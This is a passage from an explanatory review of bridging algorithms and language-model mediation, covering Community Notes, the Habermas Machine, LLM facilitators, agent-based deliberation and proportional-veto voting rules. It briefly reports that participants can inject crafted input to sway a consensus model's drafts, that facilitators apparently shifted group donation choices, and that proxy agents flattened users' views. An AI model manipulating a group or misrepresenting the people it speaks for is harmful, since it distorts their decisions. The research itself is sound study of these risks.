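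Many notes never collect enough ratings to reach the 0.40 threshold. Among 529,847 unpublished notes that met every other condition, Laprevotte found that about a third would have passed with more ratings like those they already had. Under the formula, even a mildly favourable rating can lower a note's score by bringing down its average. Since late 2025, X has also used a second model that can publish notes with fewer ratings.

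The position axis is a simplification too. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) notes that X still uses a single dimension to avoid overfitting (fitting chance patterns in the data) and expects to add more as the data grow. In *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) tested whether one axis is adequate outside the United States, where X developed the system. They compared the positions with independent estimates of users' politics in 13 countries and found that the axis matched the main political divide in all of them. In the United States, about 95% of notes on posts by Republican members of Congress fell on one side of zero, and about 95% of notes on Democrats' posts fell on the other.

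### What Community Notes has achieved

Misleading posts spread less once a note appears on them. Laprevotte cites earlier studies that found reshares fell by 45% to 62%. *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (2025) reached a similar conclusion from 40,078 posts, using records of each post's engagement before and after a note appeared.

Most notes never appear, or appear late. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti analysed all the notes written up to March 2025. Of those calling a post misleading, X had shown 12.0%, raters had agreed that 2.8% were unhelpful, and the remaining 85% had no verdict. Published notes appear an average of 26 hours after the post, while half of a post's reposts typically come within about six hours. This may be why notes have a smaller effect across the whole platform than on individual posts. Laprevotte cites a study of the programme's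 staggered launch that found only limited reductions in total engagement with misinformation.

Public corrections also did not detectably reduce users' later misleading posts in *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026). The paper compared users whose posts received a visible note with users whose posts had only a proposed note that X never showed.

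Bridging may have changed how people rated notes more than how they wrote them. Before 28 February 2022, the programme used a form of majority rule, under which a note counted as helpful if at least 84% of its raters said so. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026) compares the months before and after the change. Contributors became less clearly divided into two opposing camps, and a measure of this division fell from 0.74 to 0.65. However, the share of negative interactions rose from 32% to 39%. Fewer notes received a verdict under the new rule. Outside evaluators scored a sample of 160 notes higher after the change, but the difference was not statistically significant.

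The pattern held among contributors who were active in both periods, so newcomers alone cannot explain it. But other things on the platform changed over the same months, and Bertani and colleagues do not claim to have shown cause and effect.

### When one side refuses to agree

Bridging does worst on the subjects that divide people most. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti compared notes about four elections with all notes from the same weeks:

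| Election | Election notes shown | All notes shown |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | 6.9% | 14.7% |
| United Kingdom, 2024 | 8.2% | 10.9% |
| France, 2024 | 12.8% | 16.8% |
| Germany, 2025 | 8.6% | 11.9% |

By contrast, X showed 39% of notes about scams, fraud and impersonation, which no political group defends. These percentages don't measure how many of the hidden election notes were accurate, and some probably should have been hidden.

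A clearer case is from June 2026, when posts on X falsely claimed that Spencer Pratt, a conservative candidate in the Los Angeles mayoral primary, had received none of 24,000 newly counted votes. An automated news feed had updated the other leading candidates' totals a minute before Pratt's, and he had received 21,870 votes across the two updates, more than either main rival. DiResta (2026), in *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election*, found 60 notes on 29 posts that made the claim. The posts had about 25 million views in total. Fifty-one of the notes correctly refuted the claim, but X showed none of them. Nearly all had plenty of ratings but no agreement across viewpoints.

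DiResta concludes that disagreement along party lines can block a basic fact-check. The problem extended beyond Los Angeles. NewsGuard, which tracks misinformation, found that Community Notes had failed to flag 93.1% of the false claims it studied about the November 2026 midterm elections, according to The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026). Organised groups could also block notes deliberately. Laprevotte cites simulations in which 5–20% of raters, acting together, suppressed helpful notes they had targeted.

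This flaw is more serious for factual claims than for policy proposals. A bridging score should register one camp's refusal to support a policy, but a camp's refusal to accept a candidate's vote count has no bearing on whether the count is correct. DiResta still supports Community Notes as a complement to professional fact-checking, partly because many people distrust the professionals.

Other platforms and researchers are trying to ease the bottleneck. Meta began with X's formula for its own version of Community Notes, but *Community Notes PAO Request* (2025), which Meta sent to its Oversight Board, describes a replacement that measures "helpfulness" and "consensus" separately and then combines them. Laprevotte proposes publishing a note when the evidence from its raters is at least as strong, on eight separate measures, as the evidence behind several notes that X has already published.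 In a replay of 857,256 past notes, this rule would have published 35,945 extra ones. Contributors whose ratings X marks as population-sampled rated the extra notes about as highly as those that only X's system published.

X has also increased the supply of notes by letting AI systems write them. R Street's *AI Writers on Community Notes* (2026) counted 31,464 AI-written notes between September 2025 and March 2026, or 7.4% of the total. X showed 18% of them, more than double the rate for human-written notes. AI systems' share of notes has since grown, and eight bots now write half of all notes, according to Indicator's *8 AI bots now write 50% of X's Community Notes*. More and better drafts may help on many topics, but the 13 notes about the Los Angeles rumour written entirely by AI systems fared no better than the rest.

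### Do vague statements win?

Bridging may reward vague statements, such as the call for "fair regulation" in Taiwan, and only postpone the argument. Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026) expected to find this effect and tested for it in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*.

The DELTA measure treats a text as ambiguous if people disagree about what it implies in particular cases. Each rater reads a policy and a case, then answers two questions: does the policy permit this, and does the policy prohibit it? A rater who answers yes and no scores 1, one who answers no and yes scores 0, and one who gives the same answer to both scores ½. The score of ½ is for policies that do not settle the case. For example, a ban on using AI for homework leaves unclear whether a student may use AI to quiz herself.

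If *x* is the average score across raters, the disagreement on that case is 4*x*(1 − *x*). This is 0 if everyone is sure of the same answer, 0.64 if the raters split 80 to 20, and 1 if they split evenly. A policy's DELTA score is the average disagreement over all the cases.

Asking people about every combination would be slow, so Dong and colleagues used language models to write the cases and simulate the raters. They tested this method on 20 university speech policies, each also judged by 30 Americans split evenly between Democrats, Republicans and independents. The rank correlation between the simulated and human scores was 0.48, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. This is a moderate match, but much better than the result of asking a language model how ambiguous each policy sounded.

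They then scored statements from four Polis conversations, one on Uber in Taiwan and three from Austria's climate assembly. Each conversation had two main opinion groups, and the bridging score was the lower of the two groups' agreement rates, not counting people who passed. Dong and colleagues report that this score closely tracks Polis's product in these data, so the choice between the two probably matters less here than in the three-group example. To avoid judging statements on a handful of votes, in the main analysis they kept only statements that at least 20% of each group had responded to, which left between 63 and 133 per conversation.

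More ambiguous statements did not attract more support across the groups in any of the four conversations. Changing the 20% cutoff did not produce a stable positive relationship between ambiguity and support either. In the Austrian conversation on energy, clearer statements tended to attract slightly more support across the groups, with rank correlations between ambiguity and support of −0.14 to −0.30 at cutoffs from 10% to 40%.

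The second test used data from the Habermas Machine, the AI mediator that drafts statements for small groups. Dong and colleagues analysed 203 rounds of discussion in Britain in which members had started on opposite sides of a question, such as whether to raise the minimum wage. When the winning statements were more ambiguous, fewer people strongly agreed with them and more slightly agreed or were neutral. The share who disagreed changed only modestly, so vagueness seemed to weaken support without persuading opponents.

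This is fairly good evidence against a strong general advantage for vague wording, but it doesn't rule out a modest one. Nobody checked the simulated raters against humans on the Polis or Habermas Machine statements, and the Polis ratings were based on machine translations from Chinese and German. Noise in the ambiguity ratings tends to weaken correlations, making a real effect harder to detect. Dong and colleagues also did not adjust for other differences between statements, such as length.

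A correlation across a hundred statements can also fail to reveal that a few of the top-ranked ones are vague, and organisers publish the top-ranked ones. In 2023, Konya and colleagues suggested checking a policy directly by giving it to human raters and comparing how they interpret it across various cases. Organisers could do this for a shortlist of ten statements, using raters from each opinion group, at far less cost than for a whole conversation.

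## Drafting group statements with language models

A scoring rule can only choose among existing statements. If people write only for their own side, even the best statement may have little support from the other. A language model can use everyone's opinions to draft new statements for the group to judge. Researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, tested this idea in 2022 and published a more elaborate system, the Habermas Machine, in 2024.

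### Predicting who will agree

Bakker and colleagues asked 3,211 people in the UK, divided into 746 small groups, to write short opinions on questions such as whether to lower speed limits. The language model Chinchilla drafted statements for each group, and the members rated every draft from 1 to 7 for agreement and for quality.

The researchers used these ratings to train two models. They trained the writer on drafts with an average quality rating of at least 6. They trained the other, a reward model, to predict how strongly someone with a given opinion would agree with a given draft. For a new group, the writer produces 16 drafts and the reward model predicts each member's agreement with each one. A welfare function then combines the predictions into a single score per draft, and the group sees the draft with the highest score:

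*W* = [(*u*₁^(1−γ) + … + *u*ₙ^(1−γ)) / *n*]^(1/(1−γ))

Here *u*₁ to *u*ₙ are the members' predicted levels of agreement, and γ sets how much inequality lowers a draft's score. The formula covers the same range as the scores for opinion groups, but uses individuals instead of groups. It gives the plain average of the agreement levels at γ = 0, approaches the *n*th root of their product as γ approaches 1, and approaches the lowest level as γ becomes very large.

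In a test with real groups, however, the choice of γ did not reliably change the average or the lowest agreement. The 16 drafts may have been too similar, or the predictions too inaccurate, for the choice to matter.

People preferred the full system's statements in more than 70% of comparisons with those from Chinchilla given instructions or a few examples but no further training. On about half of the questions, at least one group member took the opposite side from the others. In 40.8% of those discussions, the system produced a statement that everyone at least somewhat agreed with. People also preferred their favourite draft to their favourite opinion from another member 65% of the time, but those opinions were easier to beat because nobody had written them to win over the group.

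To check whether the model got these results by writing pleasant generalities that would suit any group, Bakker and colleagues secretly left one or two members' opinions out of some drafts. The excluded members agreed with those drafts 0.47 points less on the seven-point scale than the included members did, but rated their quality about the same. The difference in agreement shows that the opinions shaped the statements, but it is modest, and the researchers say they do not know exactly why people liked the statements. Good writing may explain some of the appeal.

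### How the Habermas Machine works

The Habermas Machine takes its name from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would reach agreement. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, describe a procedure for groups of about five people, who deal only with the system and never with one another:

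1. Each member spends five minutes writing a private opinion on a question such as "should we lower the voting age to 16?".
2. The writer model drafts 16 group statements from these opinions.
3. A reward model predicts how each member would rank the 16 drafts.
4. A simulated election, using the predicted rankings, picks a winner. The system repeats steps 2 to 4 to produce several winners, usually four.
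5. The members rate and rank these statements themselves, and a real election selects one.
6. Each member privately writes a critique of the selected statement.
7. The system drafts revised statements from the opinions, the selected statement and the critiques, and the members rank them again.
8. The members choose between the initial winner and the revised one.

One question takes about 15 minutes. The model that writes the statements is again a trained version of Chinchilla, and the reward model is a much smaller version of the same model.

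Both elections use the Schulze method, which compares the drafts two at a time. A draft that beats every other draft wins, and a further rule settles cycles like the one in Condorcet's paradox. The method needs only rankings, so it no longer matters whether one person's rating of 6 means the same as another's.

The method also stops similar drafts from splitting the vote. Suppose three of five members want a congestion charge, and the writer produces three nearly identical drafts in favour and one against. If each supporter prefers a different draft, the opposing draft wins a simple count of first choices with two votes. In paired comparisons, every favourable draft beats it by three to two. However, the same three members can also overrule the other two every time, which is why some researchers want a rule with guarantees for minorities.

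### Against human mediators

To compare the system with people, Tessler and colleagues formed 75 groups of six and picked one member of each at random to be the mediator. The mediators received training and earned a bonus each time the group preferred their statement. The other members saw one statement from the mediator and one from the model, and they preferred the model's 56% of the time.

That is a modest lead over amateurs, and professional mediators might have done better. The model took seconds to write a statement, while the people took several minutes. Its statements were longer, averaging 126 words against 105. Length affected the ratings, but raters still agreed more with the model's statements after an adjustment for length.

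Another 155 people, who had not taken part in the discussions, judged the model's statements clearer, more informative and better at capturing the majority's view. According to the paper's summary, outside judges also rated them higher for perceived fairness, but in the detailed results these raters saw no significant difference in whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority's view. They did think the model's statements were less likely to express the writer's own opinion.

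The human mediators did not receive critiques, so Tessler and colleagues tested the critique stage separately, with 1,692 people in 349 groups. Members chose the revised statement over the initial one 64% to 68% of the time. To check whether people favoured revisions simply because they had worked on them, the researchers ran another experiment in which 245 people wrote critiques and then ranked statements that used the critiques alongside statements that ignored them. The statements that used the critiques ranked higher.

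### What moved people's opinions

Participants also rated their own position on each question before and after the session. Tessler and colleagues measured a group's agreement as the gap between the percentage of members on one side and the percentage on the other. A group of five scores 20 if it splits three to two, 60 if it splits four to one and 100 if it is unanimous.

On average, this measure rose by about eight points after discussions with the Habermas Machine. The score rises by 40 points when one person in a group of five switches from the minority to the majority, so the average gain equals about one such switch in every five discussions. In the first of three experiments, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Participants said their view had moved closer to the group's in 30% of rounds and had not changed in 60%.

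Another 372 people read and rated one another's opinions without receiving a group statement, and their agreement did not change. Reading opponents' views, at least briefly and anonymously, was therefore not enough to bring people together.

This comparison does not isolate the effect of the language model. Members of the mediated groups also considered a shared text, ranked several versions of it and wrote critiques. Any of these steps could have changed their opinions.

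In the experiment with human mediators, opinions converged to a similar degree in the rounds where the human's statement won, even though these groups had no critique stage. Tessler and colleagues suggest that the cause may be caucus mediation itself, whether the mediator is a human or a language model. In caucus mediation, the mediator consults each person privately and then makes a proposal.

That seems the more likely explanation, but the evidence for it is weak. The analysis was exploratory, and members of these groups had read the model's statement as well as the human's, so the model's statement could have influenced them too. A better test would give some groups only human statements and others only the model's.

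### The minority's share

About 77% of the discussions in the three main experiments began with some disagreement. The majority grew in 29–32% of them and the minority in 20–26%. Opinion moved in both directions, though more often towards the majority, which suggests that convergence was not simply dissenters giving in.

Tessler and colleagues also tested whether the statements themselves favoured the majority. They used software to convert each opinion and statement into a list of 768 numbers representing its meaning, and placed each one on a line between "yes" and "no" answers to the question. They then calculated which mixture of majority and minority opinions best matched each statement's position.

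Minorities made up 29% of members on average. Their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the initial statements and 0.36 in the revised ones, so the critiques seem to have given dissenters slightly more than proportional weight. The measure is rough, since a written opinion's place on the line explained only about 41% of the variation in how people rated their own positions. A statement can also describe the minority's worries at length and still recommend what the majority wants.

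### A virtual citizens' assembly

Most participants in these experiments came from an online crowdsourcing platform. For the last experiment, the Sortition Foundation, which organises citizens' assemblies, recruited 200 people to match the UK population by age, gender, ethnicity, socioeconomic status and region. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution*, a 2026 review, wrongly describes all 5,734 participants as representative. The 200 met online for three weekly one-hour sessions and discussed the same nine questions in small groups. Unlike most citizens' assemblies, this one had no expert testimony or fact-finding stage.

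Agreement within groups rose again. Because every group discussed the same questions, the researchers could also look for shifts across the whole assembly, and they found some evidence of a common direction on five of the nine:

| Position | Agreed before | Agreed after |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter the UK | 39% | 51% |
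| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% |
| Reach net zero carbon emissions | 75% | 80% |

The evidence was strong for the first two shifts and marginal for the others. Views on Brexit did not change. Opposition to free universal childcare from birth rose from 33% to 41%, but the change in ratings was not statistically significant.

On asylum, the shift turned a minority position into a narrow majority, so it matters whether the model pushed people there. Tessler and colleagues found no significant link between how far a group's statements leaned towards "agree" and how far its members moved that way. This is too little to support the conclusion in the paper's summary that the shifts "were not attributable to biases in the AI". The test may have missed a modest effect, and it measured only which way the statements leaned, though a statement can also persuade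 people through the arguments it includes. The study also had no unmediated assembly for comparison.

### Agreement without conversation

Philosopher of technology Henrik Skaug Sætra objects to calling any of this deliberation. In *Computation and Deliberation*, published in Communications of the ACM, Sætra argues that deliberation is a social process in which people confront one another's values and learn to respect opponents. Users of the Habermas Machine never address one another. The experiments measured whether users endorsed a text and changed their positions, but not whether they came to trust or understand people on the other side. Sætra warns that without such measurements, the system may create only an illusion of consensus.

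Other critics object to the goal of consensus. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) describes Volpe's argument that Habermas never wanted organisers to steer discussions towards consensus. A system that searches for the most acceptable wording may therefore conflict with the theory that inspired it. Palomo Hernández adds that the choice of training data, target and voting rule builds in a particular view of what deliberation is for.

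The developers have since replied to some of these criticisms. They accept that private mediation lacks the trust and empathy that can develop when people meet in person, and that a policy may fail in practice if people who accepted its wording do not trust one another. But they also see privacy as an advantage, because people may be franker when nobody can judge them. They think the importance of the missing relationships depends on the purpose, since a peace process may need trust above all, while a committee may only need an agreed document.

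They also define common ground modestly, as propositions that people accept for the purpose of a conversation without necessarily believing them deeply. A group statement could even record what the members still disagree about. On this view, the statement is a proposal for further discussion, and endorsing it does not settle the issue.

This is a reasonable defence of the system as a drafting tool, but it does not answer Sætra's complaint about measurement. Participants often reported learning about other viewpoints, but that is weak evidence that they respect the people who hold them. Feeling-thermometer ratings from before and after would have been an easy way to check.

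### Newer models and systems

Chinchilla dates from 2022, and newer models write better, but using one without special training would not necessarily improve the system. Tessler and colleagues found some evidence that their older, specially trained models did better than Gemini 1.5 Pro, a larger and more recent model that had instructions but no special training for the task. They expected a newer model with similar training to do better still.

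In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026) tested newer models as facilitators of live text chats. Groups of three had five minutes to discuss how to divide money among three charities, with $7,200 of real donations at stake across the experiments. Each member then proposed a division, and groups whose members agreed more had more influence over the final payout.

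The larger experiment, with 675 people in 225 groups, compared three conditions: no facilitator, one that summarised the discussion, and one that intervened when it detected problems such as premature agreement. Both facilitators used Gemini 2.5 Flash. Neither significantly increased agreement, although participants preferred having one. Agreement had little room to rise, since the median group in the first round already scored 91 out of 100 after talking.

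The facilitators in this study had no group statement to draft and put to a vote, so it did not replicate the Habermas Machine. The result fits the idea that the Habermas Machine's procedure matters more than the presence of a capable model, but a five-minute discussion about charities is weak evidence about a dispute over immigration.

Parisi and colleagues also found that a facilitator can change what people decide without changing how much they agree. The Global Fund for Women's share was 5.5 percentage points lower with the facilitator that stepped in, and 3.8 points lower with the one that summarised, than with no facilitator. The chat records suggest that facilitators repeated unusual proposals, giving them more weight. This analysis was exploratory, but it supports Sætra's warning that people may trust an apparently neutral machine too readily. Participants often said the facilitators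 made the discussion more inclusive, but messages were no more evenly spread among members.

Facilitators may be more useful when people hold different facts. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026) tested three-person groups choosing between candidates, one of whom was the correct choice. A model that facilitated the whole group was best at bringing out information about the correct candidate. In half of its 46 groups, at least two members gained access to all of that candidate's exceptional attributes. Political disputes are harder because people who share all the facts can still want different things.

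Some newer projects aim at larger groups. Tessler and colleagues tested the method on groups of up to five and suggested that it could in theory serve hundreds of people. The developers have since cautioned that maximising endorsement in a large, diverse group might produce short, bland statements, and they propose working in stages instead. A thousand people could start at 100 virtual tables of ten. The system would then look for agreement among ten tables at a time, and finally among the ten resulting clusters.

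*Habermolt* is a public website designed to reduce the time people need to spend taking part. Each user has an AI agent that interviews them, stores a description of their views and joins discussions while the user is away. The agents write opinions, propose group statements and rank one another's proposals, and the website uses the Schulze method to pick a winner from these rankings.

So far, the agents seem to make their users' opinions sound more alike than they are. Opinions that agents wrote from stored descriptions resembled one another more than those written after an interview on the topic, although only 33 were written after an interview. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same four words. Users can correct an agent that misrepresents them, but only 8 of the 91 who had submitted an opinion through the site's own agents had ever revised one.

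The site's developers also compared ten ways of producing a group statement and report that statements that suit everyone tend to be generic, while specific ones lose support. Their evidence is shaky, because it covers only ten discussions and relies on two language models as judges. Statements from a model told to be specific represented users better than a simple baseline in 26% of cases according to one judge and 87% according to the other. The website's usual method scored 62% and 93%, so being specific lowered the score only slightly with the second judge.

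Participants in Israeli–Palestinian peace dialogues that used language models reached 84–96% agreement on statements such as a call for an immediate ceasefire and the release of hostages (Gudiño, Contet and colleagues, 2025). People who join a peace dialogue may be more willing to agree than those who stay away. The same paper, *Prompt Injection Vulnerability of Consensus Generating Applications in Digital Democracy*, also shows that participants can write their input to sway a model's drafts.

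Many people may not want to take part if AI is involved. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* cites a survey in which 1,850 Germans were less willing to join a deliberation if AI helped to run it, especially if they were already sceptical of AI. Respondents saw no AI-written statements, so the survey measured their reaction to the idea and not to the results.

Developers could test mediators more cheaply by using language models as the participants, but the results would be misleading if simulated people agree too easily. Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, gave model agents the initial answers of people who had discussed a logic puzzle in groups, then had the agents discuss the puzzle. The agents reached full consensus far more often than the people had. The gap was still 34 to 44 percentage points after Shao adjusted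 for differences in participation, since some of the people had never posted anything. The extra agreement did not make the agents' answers more accurate.

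## Protecting minorities when one statement is chosen

The Habermas Machine picks statements by Schulze's rule, which always lets a bare majority decide the outcome. Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, argue that a search for common ground needs a rule that lets minorities block the statements they object to most. Other researchers publish several statements so that each sizeable group has one that represents its views.

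### How a majority rule can pick an insult

Schulze's rule picks the statement that beats every other one in paired comparisons. If the results form a cycle, it compares chains of victories, where a chain's strength is that of its weakest victory. Suppose 70% of voters prefer *x* to *y*, 65% prefer *y* to *z*, and 60% prefer *z* to *x*. The chain from *x* through *y* to *z* has a strength of 65, which is more than the 60 for *z*'s direct victory over *x*. By the same reasoning, *x* finishes ahead of *y*, so *x* wins.

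The rule is also clone-proof. Clones are statements that every voter treats alike, and adding more of them does not change whether a clone wins. This property stops similar drafts from splitting the vote, but it can work against a minority.

Chooi and colleagues imagine a language model that writes a neutral summary 99% of the time and insults a minority the other 1%. A hundred drafts might include 99 neutral ones and one insult. Suppose the voters see the neutral drafts as interchangeable, and 51 of 100 voters slightly prefer the insult. The insult then beats every neutral draft by 51 to 49 and wins. A clone-proof voting rule treats the 99 neutral drafts as one, so the insult's rarity doesn't count against it.

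Clone-proofness also protects less against near-duplicates than it seems to. Chooi and colleagues call it brittle because it covers only exact clones. If a few voters rank two similar drafts slightly differently, the number of such drafts can still affect the result.

### Blocking in proportion to numbers

In 1981, the economist Hervé Moulin proposed a rule that gives every coalition of voters blocking power in proportion to its size. A coalition with a share *s* of the voters blocks a statement if the alternatives that every member prefers to it make up more than 1 − *s* of the total. The proportional veto core is the set of statements that no coalition blocks.

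With ten voters and ten equally weighted statements, three voters have a share of 0.3. They need more than seven statements that they all prefer, so at least eight. Larger coalitions need fewer:

| Voters in the coalition | Statements they must all prefer |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10 (impossible, as there are only nine others) |
| 2 | 9 |
| 3 | 8 |
| 5 | 6 |
| 7 | 4 |
| 10 | 1 |

Suppose seven of the ten voters rank statement A first and the other three rank it last. Schulze's rule picks A. Under Moulin's rule, the three block A because they all prefer the other nine statements. But the three cannot impose their own favourite, since the seven can block any statement if they all prefer the same four others. If the seven have the same top four, the winner must be one of those four other than A.

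The same rule removes the insult from the earlier example. Two voters out of 100 can block a statement if they both prefer more than 98 other statements to it, and any two people who dislike the insult both prefer 99 others.

Unlike lowest-group support, this rule does not require defining the groups beforehand. It covers every possible coalition, including those whose members are spread across all the political parties. But a small group can veto only a few statements. For example, three like-minded voters out of ten can rule out their two least favourite. In general, *Veto Proportionality in Multiwinner Voting with Ranked Preferences* (2026) describes each voter as having a veto over just under *m*/*n* statements, where *m* is the number of statements and *n* the number of voters.

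Moulin also proved that a finite list of statements always has at least one survivor. Several simple voting procedures are guaranteed to find one, including SerialVeto and SimultaneousVeto, both listed in *Proportional Representation for Almost-Solid Coalitions and the Proportional Veto Core for Rankings* (2026).

### Searching an unlimited supply of statements

A language model can keep writing new statements indefinitely, so there is no fixed list from which to calculate a share. Chooi and colleagues instead use the probability that the model will write each statement. A coalition with 30% of the voters blocks a statement if there is a more than 70% chance that the model will write one that all the coalition's members prefer to it.

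This version needs some tolerance, ε, because with unlimited statements the core can be empty. If everyone prefers statement 2 to statement 1, statement 3 to statement 2, and so on for ever, all the voters together block every statement. With the tolerance, a coalition can block a statement only if it prefers more than 1 − *s* + ε of the model's output to that statement. If ε is 0.05, the 30% coalition must prefer more than 75%. For any ε above zero, the statements that no coalition can block make up at least ε of the model's output.

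Each statement also has a critical ε, the smallest tolerance at which nobody blocks it. Statements with a lower critical ε have a better claim to be common ground.

The algorithm for finding such a statement is short:

1. Ask the model for a large number of statements.
2. Pick a voter at random and ask which of the remaining statements they like least.
3. Remove that statement.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until one statement is left.

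For example, suppose ten voters each remove one of eleven statements, and three of them want to block the survivor. To do so, all three must prefer the same eight or more statements to the survivor, because blocking requires more than 70% of the eleven. But each of them removed a statement when they could have removed the survivor, so they liked the removed statement less. Excluding those three statements and the survivor itself leaves at most seven that all three could prefer, so they can't block it.

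The rest of the proof shows that a large enough random sample of voters and statements gives nearly the same answer as the whole population and the model's full output. The required sample size grows roughly with 1/ε², where ε is the tolerance, so halving the tolerance about quadruples the sample size. The sample size does not depend on the number of voters, so it is the same for a town as for a country.

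For a tolerance of 0.1 and 95% certainty, the proven guarantee still requires about 10,800 statements and almost as many answers from voters. The first voter would have to find their least favourite among all 10,800. Comparing two statements at a time would be easier for voters, but the whole process would take about 58 million comparisons. A real consultation would have to use a smaller sample and give up the proven guarantee, or let a model predict people's answers.

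Chooi and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can avoid the 1/ε² growth. Suppose the voters split evenly between two statements, and the model writes one of them slightly more often. Finding out which one takes many samples, just as it takes many tosses to find out which way a slightly biased coin leans. Producing a good statement is much easier than identifying it, since 30 random statements are enough to include at least one from the core at the same tolerance and certainty.

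### Results on simulated voters

Chooi and colleagues tested several voting rules on six political topics, using simulated voters. They took personas from a set of 1,000 invented Americans and had the language model gpt-5-mini write a statement for each persona and rank the statements from that persona's point of view. Each test had 100 voters and 100 statements. The voting rules used only 20 of each to pick a winner, and the researchers then calculated the winner's critical ε from the full set.

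The table gives the average critical ε in percentage points, and lower values are better. In veto by consumption, all voters wear down their least favourite statements at the same time. The Borda count gives each statement points according to its place in each ranking.

| Rule | Abortion | Average of six topics |
|---|---|---|
| Veto by consumption | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borda count | 0.75 | 0.26 |
| Schulze | 1.08 | 0.47 |
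| Instant-runoff voting | 2.03 | 1.28 |
| Most first choices | 8.65 | 3.37 |
| Random statement | 6.09 | 1.80 |

Schulze's average is about ten times the veto rule's, but still under half a percentage point. So although Schulze's rule can pick a statement that a minority detests, it seldom came close to doing so in these tests. Choosing the statement with the most first choices did worse than picking one at random, probably because one camp's favourite can be hated by everyone else.

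They also asked a GPT model to write new common-ground statements. With voters from the full range of personas, these statements did about as well as those chosen by the ordinary voting rules. With only conservative voters, they did much worse. On abortion, their average critical ε was 28 points when the model was given only the topic and 11 points when it was given descriptions of the voters. The veto rule scored 0.13 points, and a random statement scored 18. The model's statements seem to have reflected the views of a broader public than the voters they were written for.

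The ranking of the rules may carry over to real voters, since Chooi and colleagues found the same order in Preflib, a library of real-world preference data. The sizes of the gaps between the rules are less certain. Shao's simulated groups agreed too readily on a logic puzzle, but when Shao replayed a classroom discussion among 20 people in Japan about the ethics of AI in hiring, the simulated participants held on to their opinions more than the real ones did. These results suggest that simulated disagreement can be too low or too high depending on the task, though the classroom sample is very small.

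### Who controls the supply of statements

How well a minority is protected depends on which statements the model tends to write. Suppose 100 voters are split into camps of 55 and 45, and each voter contributes one statement. Every voter prefers any statement from their own camp to any from the other. The 55 can block everything the 45 wrote. If the 45 all rank the majority's statements in the same order, they can block the 44 they like least, leaving the 11 they mind least.

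Now suppose the voters and the rule stay the same, but the supply contains 90 statements from the majority's point of view and 10 from the minority's. The 45 minority voters can still rule out 44 statements, but 46 of the majority's remain, including many that the minority could have blocked before.

The proportional veto core counts exact duplicates among the candidate statements. Counting them shows which statements are common, so an insult can be treated as unusual, but it also means that someone could weaken a minority by flooding the supply with copies. Schulze's rule is less exposed to this problem because it ignores exact duplicates.

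Chooi and colleagues accept that voters must find the distribution broadly acceptable. They suggest using a base model, which has not yet been trained to act as an assistant, because such models seem more politically moderate. Organisers could instead pick a random voter and have a model write from that person's perspective, as in the paper's experiments. They could also give more weight to statements that voters value highly, but this can remove the minority's protection altogether. If 55% of voters care only about one statement, it becomes the only one in the core at a tolerance of 0.05, however much the other 45% detest it.

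None of these choices is neutral, and whoever writes the model's instructions may not realise that they are also deciding how much each group can block. Using one statement per participant seems easiest to defend, because nobody can gain power by submitting more. Organisers would still have to decide who counts as a participant.

Because the procedure always produces a winner, even a fair supply of statements doesn't guarantee that the minority will accept it. In the example of the two camps, the winner comes from the majority's side, and all 45 members of the minority may reject it. Rankings show which statements people prefer, but not whether they agree with any of them, so an organiser who wants to call the winner a consensus still has to ask people whether they agree with it.

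### Publishing several statements

If no single statement can represent everyone, organisers can publish several. Choosing the most popular ones can leave out a large minority. Halpern, Kehne and colleagues (2022) point out in *Representation with Incomplete Votes* that if 51% of participants agree with one set of statements and 49% with another, a list of the most popular statements will contain only the first set.

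Their alternative is justified representation, a standard from the study of committee elections. If 100 people are choosing a slate of five statements, any 20 who all agree with the same statement are numerous enough to deserve a place on the slate, so at least one of them must agree with something on it. This is a weak guarantee, since the other 19 may agree with nothing on the slate. A stronger version guarantees more to larger groups. If 40 people all agree with the same two statements, at least one of them must agree with two statements on the slate.

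Proportional approval voting meets both standards. Each person adds 1 point to a slate's score for the first statement they agree with, ½ for the second, ⅓ for the third, and so on. In the 51/49 case, a slate of five majority statements scores 51 × (1 + ½ + ⅓ + ¼ + ⅕), or about 116. A slate of three majority statements and two minority statements scores 167, the highest of any split.

The method assumes that every participant has voted on every comment. But in the Polis conversation about Uber in Taiwan, participants voted on about 5% of the comments on average. Halpern and colleagues prove that a system which decides in advance what to show each person may need an impractical number of voters, growing with at least the eleventh power of the number of comments. If the system uses earlier votes to choose what to show next, the number of voters it needs grows only slightly faster than the number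 of comments.

They tested this on 13 sets of Polis votes, using software to fill in missing votes and removing comments that more than 60% of people approved. Their best adaptive method asked each person about only 20 comments, and its slate met a condition that guarantees the stronger standard in 83% of the tests. A list of the most popular comments, chosen with access to every vote, failed that condition in 38% of the tests, though failing it does not prove that a slate is unfair. In a second test, which used votes from a left-leaning and a conservative forum on Reddit, about a quarter of voters agreed with at most one of the ten most popular comments. Proportional approval voting reduced this share to under a tenth.

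### Writing the slate with a language model

Halpern and colleagues choose from comments that participants wrote, while *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) uses a language model to write new ones. It also requires a balanced slate, in which each of the *k* statements represents an equal share of the people. Otherwise, a slate could contain one statement for nine people who share a view and another for the one person who disagrees, which would make the two views look equally common.

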